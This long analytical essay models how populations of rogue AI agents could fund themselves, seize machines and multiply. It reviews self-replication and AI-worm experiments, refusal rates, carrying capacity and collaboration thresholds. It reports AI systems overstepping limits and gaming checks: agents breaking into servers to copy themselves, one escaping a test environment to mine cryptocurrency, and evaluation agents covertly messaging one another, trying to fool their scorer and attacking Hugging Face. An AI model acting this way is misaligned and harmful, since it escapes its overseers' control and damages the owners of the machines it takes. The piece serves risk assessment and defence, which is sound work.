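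Agents told to maximize their income would probably have earned more than these did, but none of these experiments shows an agent supporting itself. The profitable weeks in Project Vend depended on human labor, and the promising freelance results come from a benchmark in which nobody pays for the work. Qu and colleagues call self-funding agents a near-term possibility but concede that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. The rapid rise in freelance scores is the best reason to expect agents to become self-supporting.

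### When the market fills up

Even profitable units cannot multiply forever, because customers have only so much to spend. Suppose customers would pay a total of $1 million a day for the work these units can do. If each unit earns $50 a day, there is enough work for 20,000 units. A population that started with one unit and doubled every 15 days would reach that size in about seven months. After that, each new unit reduces the average income. At about 27,800 units, the average falls to $36 a day, all of which goes on rent.

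This ceiling, the carrying capacity, equals total market income divided by the cost of running one unit. Halving the rent for computing would double it to about 55,600 units. Losses lower it, because the surviving units also have to pay for replacements. If 2% of units disappear each day, growth stops at about 23,800 units, when each earns $42. Lawful competitors lower the ceiling much further. If they did 90% of the work, the rogue population would level off at about 2,800 units.

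Prices in real markets may start to fall well before the work runs out. The freelance platform Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative-AI and creative production work rose 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell 13%. If earnings kept falling at the same rate relative to growth in contracts, an income of $50 would drop to $36 once the number of contracts reached about four and a half times its starting level. This projection is crude because the mix of jobs may have changed and the sellers were mostly people using AI tools, not independent agents. A small rogue population would have almost no effect on prices itself, so the danger to its income would come from everyone else's use of AI.

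Some freelance work has already disappeared. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, Upwork's management acknowledged that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, since clients can now do many of these jobs themselves with a chatbot. Entry-level projects on the platform fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. A new seller would normally start with small, simple jobs like these.

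*Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts, which found that demand fell by about 7% in the fields most exposed to AI. In those fields, education, work history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. A unit with no work history or ratings would therefore be at less of a disadvantage than before, but it would have to compete on price, and its margin over the rent may already be thin.

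Complex work has held up better. Upwork found that earnings rose 22% in professional services where experts use AI in their own field, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports larger budgets and longer hours for AI-related projects. A unit that could do this work alone would face less pressure on its income. But clients are paying for expertise and judgment, which the freelance tests suggest agents often lack.

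Copies in one population might try to protect their income by agreeing not to undercut each other. In the contest that Vending Times describes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The models in that contest were rivals with separate bank accounts. Copies that shared a wallet would have less reason to break such an agreement, but they could not stop outsiders from charging less.

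### Identity checks, human partners and illicit income

A unit needs a way to receive its earnings. A cryptocurrency wallet requires no proof of identity, and Qu and colleagues list model providers and cloud services that accept cryptocurrency. Banks and many platforms do require proof. In UK AISI's *RepliBench*, models persuaded some simulated people to give them money but failed every identity check, although the testers expected better image generators to help later models pass.

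Of these obstacles, a one-time check raises F, the cost of starting each unit. If it adds $300, the population that earns $50 takes 30 days to double instead of 15, but it still breaks even at $36. A recurring cost raises the break-even point. For example, a payment service that kept 20% of earnings would reduce $50 to $40 and lengthen the doubling time from 15 days to 52.

A human partner can solve both problems by lending a name, a bank account and an established profile. The partner need not know that the worker is an AI. Andon Market has a legal version of this arrangement. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. A partner in a rogue population would presumably want a share of the income, and at earnings of $50 any share above 28% would stop growth. One person could serve many units, which saves money,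 but those units could all lose their income if that person quits or gets caught. If each partner could handle only a few units, the population could grow only as fast as it found new partners.

Some rogue units might turn to fraud, theft or extortion. The equation still applies, but earnings are higher, and so are losses, because victims complain and payment companies freeze accounts. Suppose crime earns $80 a day per unit but causes the population to lose 10% of its units daily. The population then grows at 4.7% a day, the same rate as a population that earns $50 a day per unit honestly and loses none. Criminal income may also come in rare, large amounts, and a small population could run out of money between them. A unit can also steal computing power, which removes the rent and most of the start-up cost, so it no longer needs to earn money.

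## Taking over other people's machines to run more copies

A unit on a stolen machine can use that machine's processors to plan and carry out the next break-in. Each newly captured machine then supplies computing power for further break-ins, so compute grows with the population.

In cybersecurity economics, an attacker's *marginal cost* is the expense of compromising one more machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, from the University of Toronto and other institutions, puts that cost at zero for its worm, which runs on stolen compute, so the attacker pays only to launch it. The longest chain of copies that Air and colleagues produced started from one A100 and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. At the $1–2 an hour they quote, renting that first machine for the whole time would cost about $3–5. The attacker's bill would not rise with the number of machines the copies went on to capture.

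Older worms also spread at no extra cost to the attacker, but each could exploit only the flaws its author had programmed it to use. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, and patching a fixed set of flaws was enough to stop it. Skilled human teams could tailor an attack to a particular target, but this took a lot of labor. The Toronto researchers argue that an AI worm removes this trade-off because it can work out a new attack for every machine at no extra cost to the attacker.

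Failed attempts still take time. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and succeeds 5% of the time. A unit then needs an average of 20 hours to add another, so the population grows if units last longer than that on average before owners remove them, and shrinks if they last less. Because this threshold doesn't depend on money, a population that steals its machines can sustain itself at a success rate that would bankrupt one that rents them.

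### Palisade's replication experiment

Air and colleagues required the model to gain access to the target machine by itself, whereas earlier replication tests, such as those in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gave it access from the start. They did more than 1,000 runs across all experiments. In a standard run, the agent received a single prompt telling it to break into a named server and set up a working copy of a model there. The prompt did not describe the server's weakness, and nobody helped the agent after the run began.

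The researchers planted one easily exploited flaw in each of four servers. Flaws of these kinds are common in real software, but the servers had no firewall, limit on repeated requests or intrusion detection. They also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real web applications rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need further steps. Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the researchers stressed that real networks are often much better protected.

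The table gives the results for the first server, counting a replica as working if it answered requests.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
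| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

If people release the population, the success rate excluding refusals is the better guide, because fine-tuning can remove most refusals. If an unmodified model starts the population by itself, the rate over all runs is more relevant, because each refusal is an attempt that adds no unit. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both succeed in 33% of the runs they don't refuse, but the small Qwen model succeeds almost twice as often over all runs because it refuses less often.

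Claude's success rate at replicating itself rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers link the improvement to better hacking and coding. The step-by-step counts suggest that better hacking contributed very little on this server. Opus 4 gained full control of it in all 36 runs, but moved the model's weights across in only 8 and got a working replica in 2. Opus 4.6 gained full control in 35 of 36 runs, moved the weights in all 35 and finished with 29 replicas. Opus 4 could already break in, but mostly failed at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine. The jump to 81% is therefore weak evidence of how either model would fare against a well-defended server.

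Air and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for the task or optimize the software around the open-weight models, and they expect that doing so could raise the success rates.

### Later copies and the four-machine chain

Air and colleagues call each step from one machine to the next a *hop*. To test later hops, they saved a captured machine as the agent had left it and ran the next attack from there, against a server with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

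The copies were no worse at breaking in, gaining full control of the target in 94% of runs at the second hop and 96% at the third, compared with 64% at the first. They were much less successful at installing a replica afterward. Full control led to a working replica in 30% of cases at the first hop, 9% at the second and 7% at the third. This may be because each agent set up its machine a little differently and left its successor a less convenient starting point. Each hop also used a different server, so the experiment does not show whether the drop came from the copies or from differences between the servers.

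A unit that succeeds 19% of the time replaces itself if it survives about five attempts, while at 6% it has to survive about 16. Three hops are too few to tell whether the rate keeps falling with each generation, but if it does, a population could grow at first and then die out with plenty of targets left.

The same Qwen model's refusal rate varied erratically, from 62% of runs at the first hop to none of 114 at the second and 78% of 421 at the third. Only 6 of the 421 third-hop runs, including refusals, produced a replica. Air and colleagues found that refusals depended partly on how the prompt described the task.

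In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new hop. In one variant, the helper agent that installed the copy also launched the copy's first attack. This variant produced a working replica in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and in 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The four-machine chain ran without any such help between hops. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. The model copied itself to the United States, and successive copies continued to Finland and then India, exploiting a different flaw each time. Each copy passed the original prompt to the next. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

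Each machine in the chain had only one target, and the researchers had set up its address in advance, so the attacking machines could not multiply. The chain is also weak evidence about how often copies succeed. If each hop worked 33% of the time, as on the first server, only about 4% of chains would complete all three hops.

### The simulator's 13,000 replicas

Palisade Research also built a public simulator that extends its laboratory results to a growing population. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 replicas in 12 simulated hours. In announcing the simulator, Palisade called the result a ceiling and explained that each model uses its own measured success rate and replication time, that copies also replicate, and that targets never run out.

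Simple arithmetic gives almost the same number. If every unit makes one attempt per round and 81% of attempts succeed, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round. After 16 rounds, one unit has become about 13,300 (1.81¹⁶). Sixteen rounds in 12 hours means 45 minutes per round, which is within the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for one replication.

The total depends heavily on how long each round takes. Rounds of 60 minutes would give about 1,200 units, and rounds of 30 minutes would give about 1.5 million. The success rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 36 runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 90%, which would give between 3,000 and 29,000 units after 16 rounds.

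The simulator's assumption that every copy inherits Opus 4.6's success rate is much harder to defend. Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so the copies in the laboratory would have been Qwen models, which succeeded 19% of the time at best. If one Opus unit keeps adding Qwen copies at 81% per round, and each of those copies adds more at 19%, there are about 66 units after 16 rounds. Copies could keep the 81% rate only by running Opus itself, which would require stolen weights or continued access through Anthropic or another provider, which could cut it off.

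The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions. All cases use 16 rounds of 45 minutes and no losses.

| Who replicates, and how often an attempt succeeds | Usable target found | Units after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit at 81% | Always | 13,300 |
| One Opus unit at 81%, Qwen copies at 19% | Always | 66 |
| One Opus unit at 81%, Qwen copies at 6% | Always | 22 |
| Every unit at 81% | One attempt in ten | 3.5 |
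| One Opus unit at 81%, Qwen copies at 19% | One attempt in ten | 2.5 |

Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself, so its descendants could plausibly keep its 33% rate. If a target were always available, one copy would become about 100 after 16 rounds.

Scarce targets reduce the 12-hour total more than anything else in the table, but they mostly delay growth as long as units survive. If one attempt in ten finds a usable machine and each unit then succeeds 81% of the time, the population doubles every 6.7 hours and still reaches 13,000 in just under four days. If one attempt in a thousand does, doubling takes about 27 days, and defenders have far longer to find and remove each unit before it adds another.

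### A worm on a network of 33 machines

In the Palisade experiment, every captured machine had to run the whole model, but the Toronto researchers tried a design in which most machines do not. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes 15 seven-day runs on a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each run started with one agent that knew nothing about the network's layout or weaknesses. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100.

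On average, the worm found 31.3 of the planted weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started a working agent on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Copying continued for five generations on average and seven at most.

Only five of the 33 machines were classed as having a graphics processor (GPU) that could host the model. Agents on the other 28 would have to send their reasoning requests to one of those five. Each GPU machine would need to serve six or seven agents for the whole network to run on its own hardware.

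The main runs did not test whether the worm could set up that hardware. The researchers had too few processors to equip every simulated network, so they answered all the agents' requests from a shared laboratory pool. In a separate test with real processors attached, the worm installed the model and launched a copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. If it gained control of GPU machines as often as it did other machines, a single try at each of the five would leave the model running on two or three. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting with one processor might have spread more slowly.

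The agents on machines without a GPU count as units because they helped add others, but they cannot operate alone. An average run ended with about 20 units. On a real network with the same hardware, all of them would rely on at most five GPU machines to reason, plus any the worm had captured elsewhere. The worm can redirect requests if one of those machines fails, but if defenders cleared all of them, the remaining agents could no longer reason.

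The population grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially, and then slowed, reaching half the network after about five days. With a constant doubling time, it would have filled the other half little more than a day later, but after seven days it had reached only 20.4 machines. Successful attacks evidently did not rise in proportion to the number of agents. The easy targets may have run out early, or the agents may have had to wait for the shared processors. Either way, the result is a reason to be wary of applying a success rate from single attempts to a whole population, which the simulator does.

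Repeated attempts on difficult machines did help, though, raising the worm's overall success rate above the 44% for a single attempt to take control. Two-thirds of the failures came from badly formed attack code, often after the agent had chosen a sound approach, and another try has a fair chance of avoiding such errors. Once an agent controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88% of the time, with the help of installation tools that the researchers had written. Without those tools, the model had often failed at this step.

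These results come from a network that was unusually easy to spread through. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and could reach every other, and none ran antivirus or other active defenses. The researchers also left stealth features out of the worm. The experiment shows that a small model can keep spreading through varied machines for a week, but it doesn't measure how quickly such a worm would find targets among well-protected machines.

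### How many machines could run a model

Writing about the Toronto worm, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that some agents may carve out "ecological niches" on the internet and live off its infrastructure. For a population that steals its compute, the size of such a niche (its carrying capacity) depends mainly on how many GPU machines are both reachable and exploitable.

In *All Compute Is Food*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, says most computers on the internet lack a good enough chip, which he calls a significant limitation. He is still concerned because a few million of the billions of computers online are suitable. He thinks finding them would be somewhat difficult, but an agent would not have to search at random. Human attackers, for example, have already reached many programmers at once by tampering with software they all use. His team did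 not test this kind of search, so his answer is a forecast.

The scarcer exploitable machines are, the smaller the population can grow. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 3 million machines have suitable processors and 1% of them are reachable and exploitable. That leaves 30,000 usable machines. With an initial reproduction number of 1.5, the carrying capacity would be 10,000 units. If only one in 10,000 machines were exploitable, there would be 300 usable machines and the population would level off at about 100. Nobody has measured what share of machines AI agents could exploit, and it would change with the agents' skill.

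Smaller models increase the number of machines that could run a copy. Air and colleagues note that the two Qwen3.6 models they tested are small enough for high-end consumer graphics cards, and Ladish says they would also run, slowly, on a Mac mini. Slow machines add fewer copies per day than you would expect from their number, because the Toronto worm needed hundreds of model requests for every target. A machine that takes ten times as long to answer each request would make roughly a tenth as many attempts before its owner noticed.

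The ceiling also depends on whether a machine can be taken over again after its owner removes the unit. The logistic equation treats it as available again. If the owner also fixes the weakness, the machine leaves the pool for good, so the population eventually runs out of targets and declines. This often limited traditional worms, because one patch protected a machine permanently. The Toronto researchers argue that their worm could return to a cleaned machine through a different weakness.

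New flaws also replenish the supply of vulnerable machines. The worm took control of three extra machines in 41 of 67 attempts, using flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. It read the public advisories during the attack. An owner who is slow to install updates would therefore stay exposed even to a population whose models never improve.

### Objections from outside experts

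The main practical objection is that the models are so large. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. A transfer of that size should stand out on a monitored company network. Watkins also thinks a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself, because it needs too much hardware.

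Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine on the kinds of machines that have suitable processors. Their agents also moved the files in several ways, and some downloaded the weights from a public site instead, so defenders could not look for a single pattern. This reply is convincing for AI companies and cloud providers, but much less so for an ordinary office network. The Toronto design weakens the objection for office networks too, since 28 of its 33 machines never needed the weights. The objection still holds for very large models. A frontier model could install a smaller model in its place, but those copies would be less capable, and in the simulator that case reduces the 13,000 units to 66.

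Watkins also described the Palisade agents' work as a series of fairly standard intrusion steps. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the result "a worm with a planner attached", although he considered the speed of improvement new. Neither description is a reason to expect slower growth, because the growth equation depends on how often an attempt succeeds, not on whether its steps are original. Familiar steps make defense easier, since security tools already look for them.

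The two sides partly agree on who would start such a population. Watkins expects criminals who use AI agents to speed up known attacks to be a more immediate danger than a frontier model roaming the internet by itself, and for now he ranks self-replication below ransomware and stolen credentials. Air and colleagues similarly see extra barriers to a population that AI starts on its own.

Stolen machines can also make it easier to earn money. Live Science mentions an experimental agent that, according to scientists linked with Alibaba, escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. A unit on a stolen machine pays no rent, so it keeps everything it earns. A unit earning $10 a day could not cover the $36 a day to rent an A100, but four such units together could. A population could then keep growing on rented machines after it had run out of machines to steal.

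## When a larger population becomes more capable: the critical population size

Break-even does not depend on population size when units work independently. But if they pool their work, a large group may succeed where a small one fails. For example, AI systems that would die out in a population of a hundred could multiply in a population of a thousand. Crawley and Tanaka built their collaborative model to find the population size at which decline turns into growth.

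### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this pattern the *Allee effect*, after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932, Allee and his colleague Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Animals in larger groups may also find mates more easily. These benefits work against the usual effect of crowding, which is less food for each animal.

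With a *weak* Allee effect, growth per member rises with population size but is positive even in the smallest populations. With a *strong* Allee effect, growth per member is negative below a certain size, the *critical population size*. A population that starts below this size tends to shrink toward extinction, and one that starts above it tends to grow. By contrast, a population slightly above or below its carrying capacity tends to return to it.

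### From one joint attempt to a critical size

In the independent model, N units make N separate attempts in each period. In the collaborative model, they make one attempt together, which succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, each existing unit adds κ units on average, or κN in total. The population still loses μN units per period, so the equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

A population still breaks even when its success probability p equals μ/κ. But p now depends on the population size N, so a population can be below break-even at one size and above it at another.

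Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Some opportunities take a longer chain of correct choices than others, so a deeper search succeeds more often. They assume that each small increase in depth resolves the same fraction of the remaining failures, at a rate ρ. Going one level deeper also multiplies the number of paths to explore by a branching factor B, so each extra level costs B times as much work as the one before. Finally, they assume that units divide the search and share what they find, which makes useful work proportional to N. Together, these assumptions give

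p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β), where β = ρ/ln B

Here N_ref is the size of a tested group, and p_ref is its success probability. The exponent β, the *collaboration gain*, sets how fast the chance of failure falls as the group grows. Each doubling in size multiplies that chance by 2^(−β). Evaluators could estimate β from success rates at several group sizes, without knowing ρ or B.

Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

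N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

As in the independent model, growth is possible only if κ is larger than μ.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents as a group and finds a success probability of 10%. Break-even is 20%, so a population of this size would shrink. With β = 0.035, each doubling removes only 2.4% of the remaining failures. The success probability rises to 12.2% for 32 agents, 14.3% for 64, 16.3% for 128 and 18.3% for 256. It reaches 20% at 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 agents, so a population larger than this could grow, even though the same model passed the test with 16 agents.

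However, growth just above the threshold is slow. With κ = 1, μ = 0.2 and one attempt a week, a population of 500 takes about 83 weeks to reach 1,000 and another 51 weeks to reach 10,000. A population of 400 takes 62 weeks to shrink to 200. Crawley and Tanaka describe crossing the threshold as takeoff, but with these values defenders would have more than a year to notice.

These figures are averages, which are a poor guide when the whole population depends on one attempt. With the same values, the population grows by 80% in a week when the attempt succeeds and shrinks by 20% when it fails. At a success rate of 20%, the average population holds steady, but one success and four failures over five weeks leave a population 26% smaller (1.8 × 0.8⁴ = 0.74). A typical population stops shrinking only when the success rate reaches about 27.5%, which in this example takes about 7,800 units. A small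 population can also grow past the size at which the average holds steady through a lucky success. A population of 300 has a 19% chance of success in a given week, and one success takes it to 540.

The gap between the average and the typical case narrows when each success is smaller. If a success adds 10% to the population and weekly losses are 2%, the break-even success rate is still 20%, and a typical population starts to grow at about 615 units.

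### How far the threshold moves

To see whether real systems fit the formula, Crawley and Tanaka used OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol working in groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. One of the benchmarks, SEC-Bench Pro, tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw. The fitted values of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 across five levels of reasoning effort. Each fit uses only three data points, and OpenAI did not report the number of trials or the margins of error. Crawley and Tanaka therefore treat the fits as a consistency check and warn against extending them to larger populations.

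Even across that narrow range, the threshold in the example falls from about 1,780 agents to about 88, because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, which is 40 at the lower value of β and about 14 at the higher. Small errors in the other inputs also matter, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None (β = 0.035, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, break-even at 20%) | 463 |
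| β = 0.025 | 1,780 |
| β = 0.069 | 88 |
| 16 agents succeed 8% of the time | 868 |
| 16 agents succeed 12% of the time | 244 |
| Break-even at 15% | 82 |
| Break-even at 25% | 2,930 |
| Break-even at 30% | 21,000 |

As with q, 50 attempts are too few to estimate p_ref this precisely, even though 50 attempts by a group of 16 would require 800 agent runs. If the group succeeded in 5 of them, the 95% confidence interval for p_ref would run from about 3% to 22%. The critical size is about 3,600 at the lower end of that interval, while at the upper end the 16 agents are already above break-even.

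The kind of task matters even more. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, the fitted β fell as reasoning effort rose, from 0.328 at the lowest setting to 0.113 at the highest, so extra agents helped least when each agent already thought for longer. These values would put the threshold between 23 and 45 agents. On SEC-Bench Pro, β showed no such decline and was highest at the highest effort.

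### Overhead, bottlenecks and congestion

Large groups may duplicate work or spend time coordinating. To account for this, Crawley and Tanaka first let useful work grow in proportion to N^0.72, more slowly than the population. The exponent matches how total output grows with group size on BrowseComp, and using it raises the critical size from 463 to 1,714. This correction is appropriate only if β measures the gain from extra work. If an evaluator estimated β from success rates at different group sizes, as in the benchmark fits, β already includes any overhead, and the correction would count it twice.

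A bottleneck could have a more serious effect. If all findings pass through one coordinator or shared channel with limited capacity, useful work levels off, and so does the success probability. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, where work begins to level off at around 1,500 units, the critical size is about 550. But a critical size exists only if β is above about 0.026. At the lowest SEC-Bench Pro estimate, 0.025, every population would decline, however large.

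Congestion could make extra units harmful. If useful work peaks at 1,500 units and then falls, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 units. Above 2,610 it shrinks back, so that size acts as a carrying capacity even when machines are plentiful. For there to be any size at which the population grows, β must be above about 0.033, and two of the five SEC-Bench Pro estimates don't meet that threshold. This version applies only if the population can't avoid congestion by leaving surplus units idle or dividing them into separate groups. If it could, it would level off as in the bottleneck case.

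### What one success is worth

The model's strongest assumption is that a joint success adds units in proportion to the size of the group. Extending the example's curve down to a single agent gives a success rate of 0.8%. Sixteen separate, independent attempts would have a 12.5% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 10% for the joint attempt. Collaboration helps in this example because all 16 agents can exploit a breakthrough, not because it makes one more likely. Expected additions per period are 1.6κ for the joint attempt and 0.13κ for separate attempts.

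That is plausible for some kinds of access. A flaw in a large cloud service might open thousands of machines, and every member of a group can use the same stolen key until someone revokes it. It is much less plausible for a single server with one graphics processor, which has room for perhaps one new unit whether ten agents or a thousand broke in.

If every joint success in the example made room for 16 new units regardless of group size, all populations of 16 or more would shrink. The success probability only doubles between 16 and 463 agents, so even a halving of κ over that range would leave the larger population no closer to growth than the smaller one.

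Crawley and Tanaka's constant loss fraction suits losses such as expired credentials, but not detection that becomes more likely as the population grows. A modest rise in μ would stop growth. If the loss fraction in the example rose by a quarter with every tenfold increase in population, no population would grow. Larger groups might suffer fewer losses if members warned one another about defenders, which would lower the threshold.

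The benchmark tasks also differ from the task of adding a unit, in which writing an exploit is only one step. In the Palisade experiments, the weaker Claude model gained full control of the first server every time but rarely installed a working replica, so collaboration on exploits would not have helped it much. A single step that teamwork does not improve can also limit p(N). If a group perfected every other step but still installed a working system only 15% of the time, it could never reach a break-even of 20%.

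### Experiments with groups of agents

The largest controlled test of group size used software engineering. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild complex programs without internet access. The agents had no central coordinator. Each chose its own part of the work, announced it to the others, shared its findings and merged its code into a common version.

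On the five hardest tasks in the benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of them, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Larger groups also organized themselves differently. In groups of 128, some agents began to choose reviewers based on the reviewers' experience, and in groups of 1,024, several specialized in merging other agents' work.

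Fitting the collaboration formula to the first and last of these figures gives β of about 0.026 for the five-task average and 0.056 for pandoc. Both are within the SEC-Bench Pro range, although the comparison is loose because passing more tests is not the same as succeeding more often. The gains were also uneven, so a test of small groups can badly underestimate what larger ones can do. From one agent to eight, β for the five tasks was only about 0.008, which would give a critical size of about 26 million in Crawley and Tanaka's example. The five-task value from the full range gives about 1,600.

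Other tasks show larger gains. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, improved from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with 16 on a web-search benchmark, and from 24% to 56% on a second benchmark. These gains correspond to a β of about 0.2. Eight agents took only about 5.4 times as many turns in total as one, partly because agents could build on results that others had already published.

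Adding agents can also make performance worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping tools and total compute the same. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which could be divided into parts. All four kinds of team did worse on a planning task whose steps had to be done in order, by as much as 70%. Teams also struggled on tasks that required many tools, because splitting a fixed amount of compute left each agent with too little to use the tools well.

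Adding a unit resembles the tasks on which teams did badly, since it requires several tools and a sequence of dependent steps. But searching for vulnerable machines is easy to divide among agents, so a group might find targets much faster than one agent but be no better at installing a model on them.

Kim and colleagues kept total compute fixed, so each member of a larger team had less of it. In the test by Zhan and colleagues, compute grew with the number of agents. This is closer to a rogue population, where a new unit normally brings its own machine or account. The six-hour limit also favored large groups, and a single agent with several weeks might have caught up. Speed still helps a growing population, because it can make more attempts before defenders respond if each one takes less time.

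Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time on the first Palisade server, well above that level. If the pattern holds for replication, a strong model gains little from working with other agents and may not need them. A critical population size matters most for weaker models, which might succeed as a group where a single agent would fail. The pattern is only a rough guide, since the study's statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in performance.

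Coordination problems appear in smaller experiments too. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents that act in simulated physical environments, performance rose and then fell as teams grew from one agent to five with a fixed budget of steps. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) increased the number of agents from 10 to 20. Most models completed more tasks in total, but efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, apparently because agents couldn't keep up with one another's requests.

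In the biggest deployment, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. This is limited evidence about the effect of population size because, as *Avalon-M1* (2026) points out, nobody tried the problem with a single agent for comparison, and human researchers moved agents and insights between groups. The paper's own study of agent organizations found that code output grew more slowly than the number of agents, while public communication grew faster.

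### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The unauthorized collaboration behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. By July 4, heavy agent activity had disabled the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also erased the notes, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations without recognizing how significant the communication was.

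On July 8, an agent with an impossible task used the rebuilt service to ask for help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that more than 50 agents found this message board within hours. By July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation had used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Most aimed to trick the automated scorer into accepting solutions to tasks they could not solve honestly. Some agents began assigning work to others, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

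The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, mainly because agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked. On July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. After a second agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds switched to the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. About 95% of these agents ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Many runs ended early on July 12, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and linked it to the attack a day later.

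The incident gives some support to the assumption that one success can benefit a whole group, because a single discovery gave hundreds of agents a route they had not found themselves. But agents with shared access also interfered with one another's work. In one message that OpenAI quotes, an agent complained that another agent's processes on the captured machines were blocking its own and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause.

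METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments were possible only because agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and OpenAI says their efforts did not improve their scores. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warns that the AI-written summaries may exaggerate how well the group coordinated. Since nobody ran smaller groups under the same conditions, the incident provides no estimate of β.

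The evidence on losses is mixed. A busy population can expose itself, as happened on July 4, when an outage led to a security response that closed routes and revoked credentials. But the group that formed four days later attacked another company before OpenAI connected the two events.

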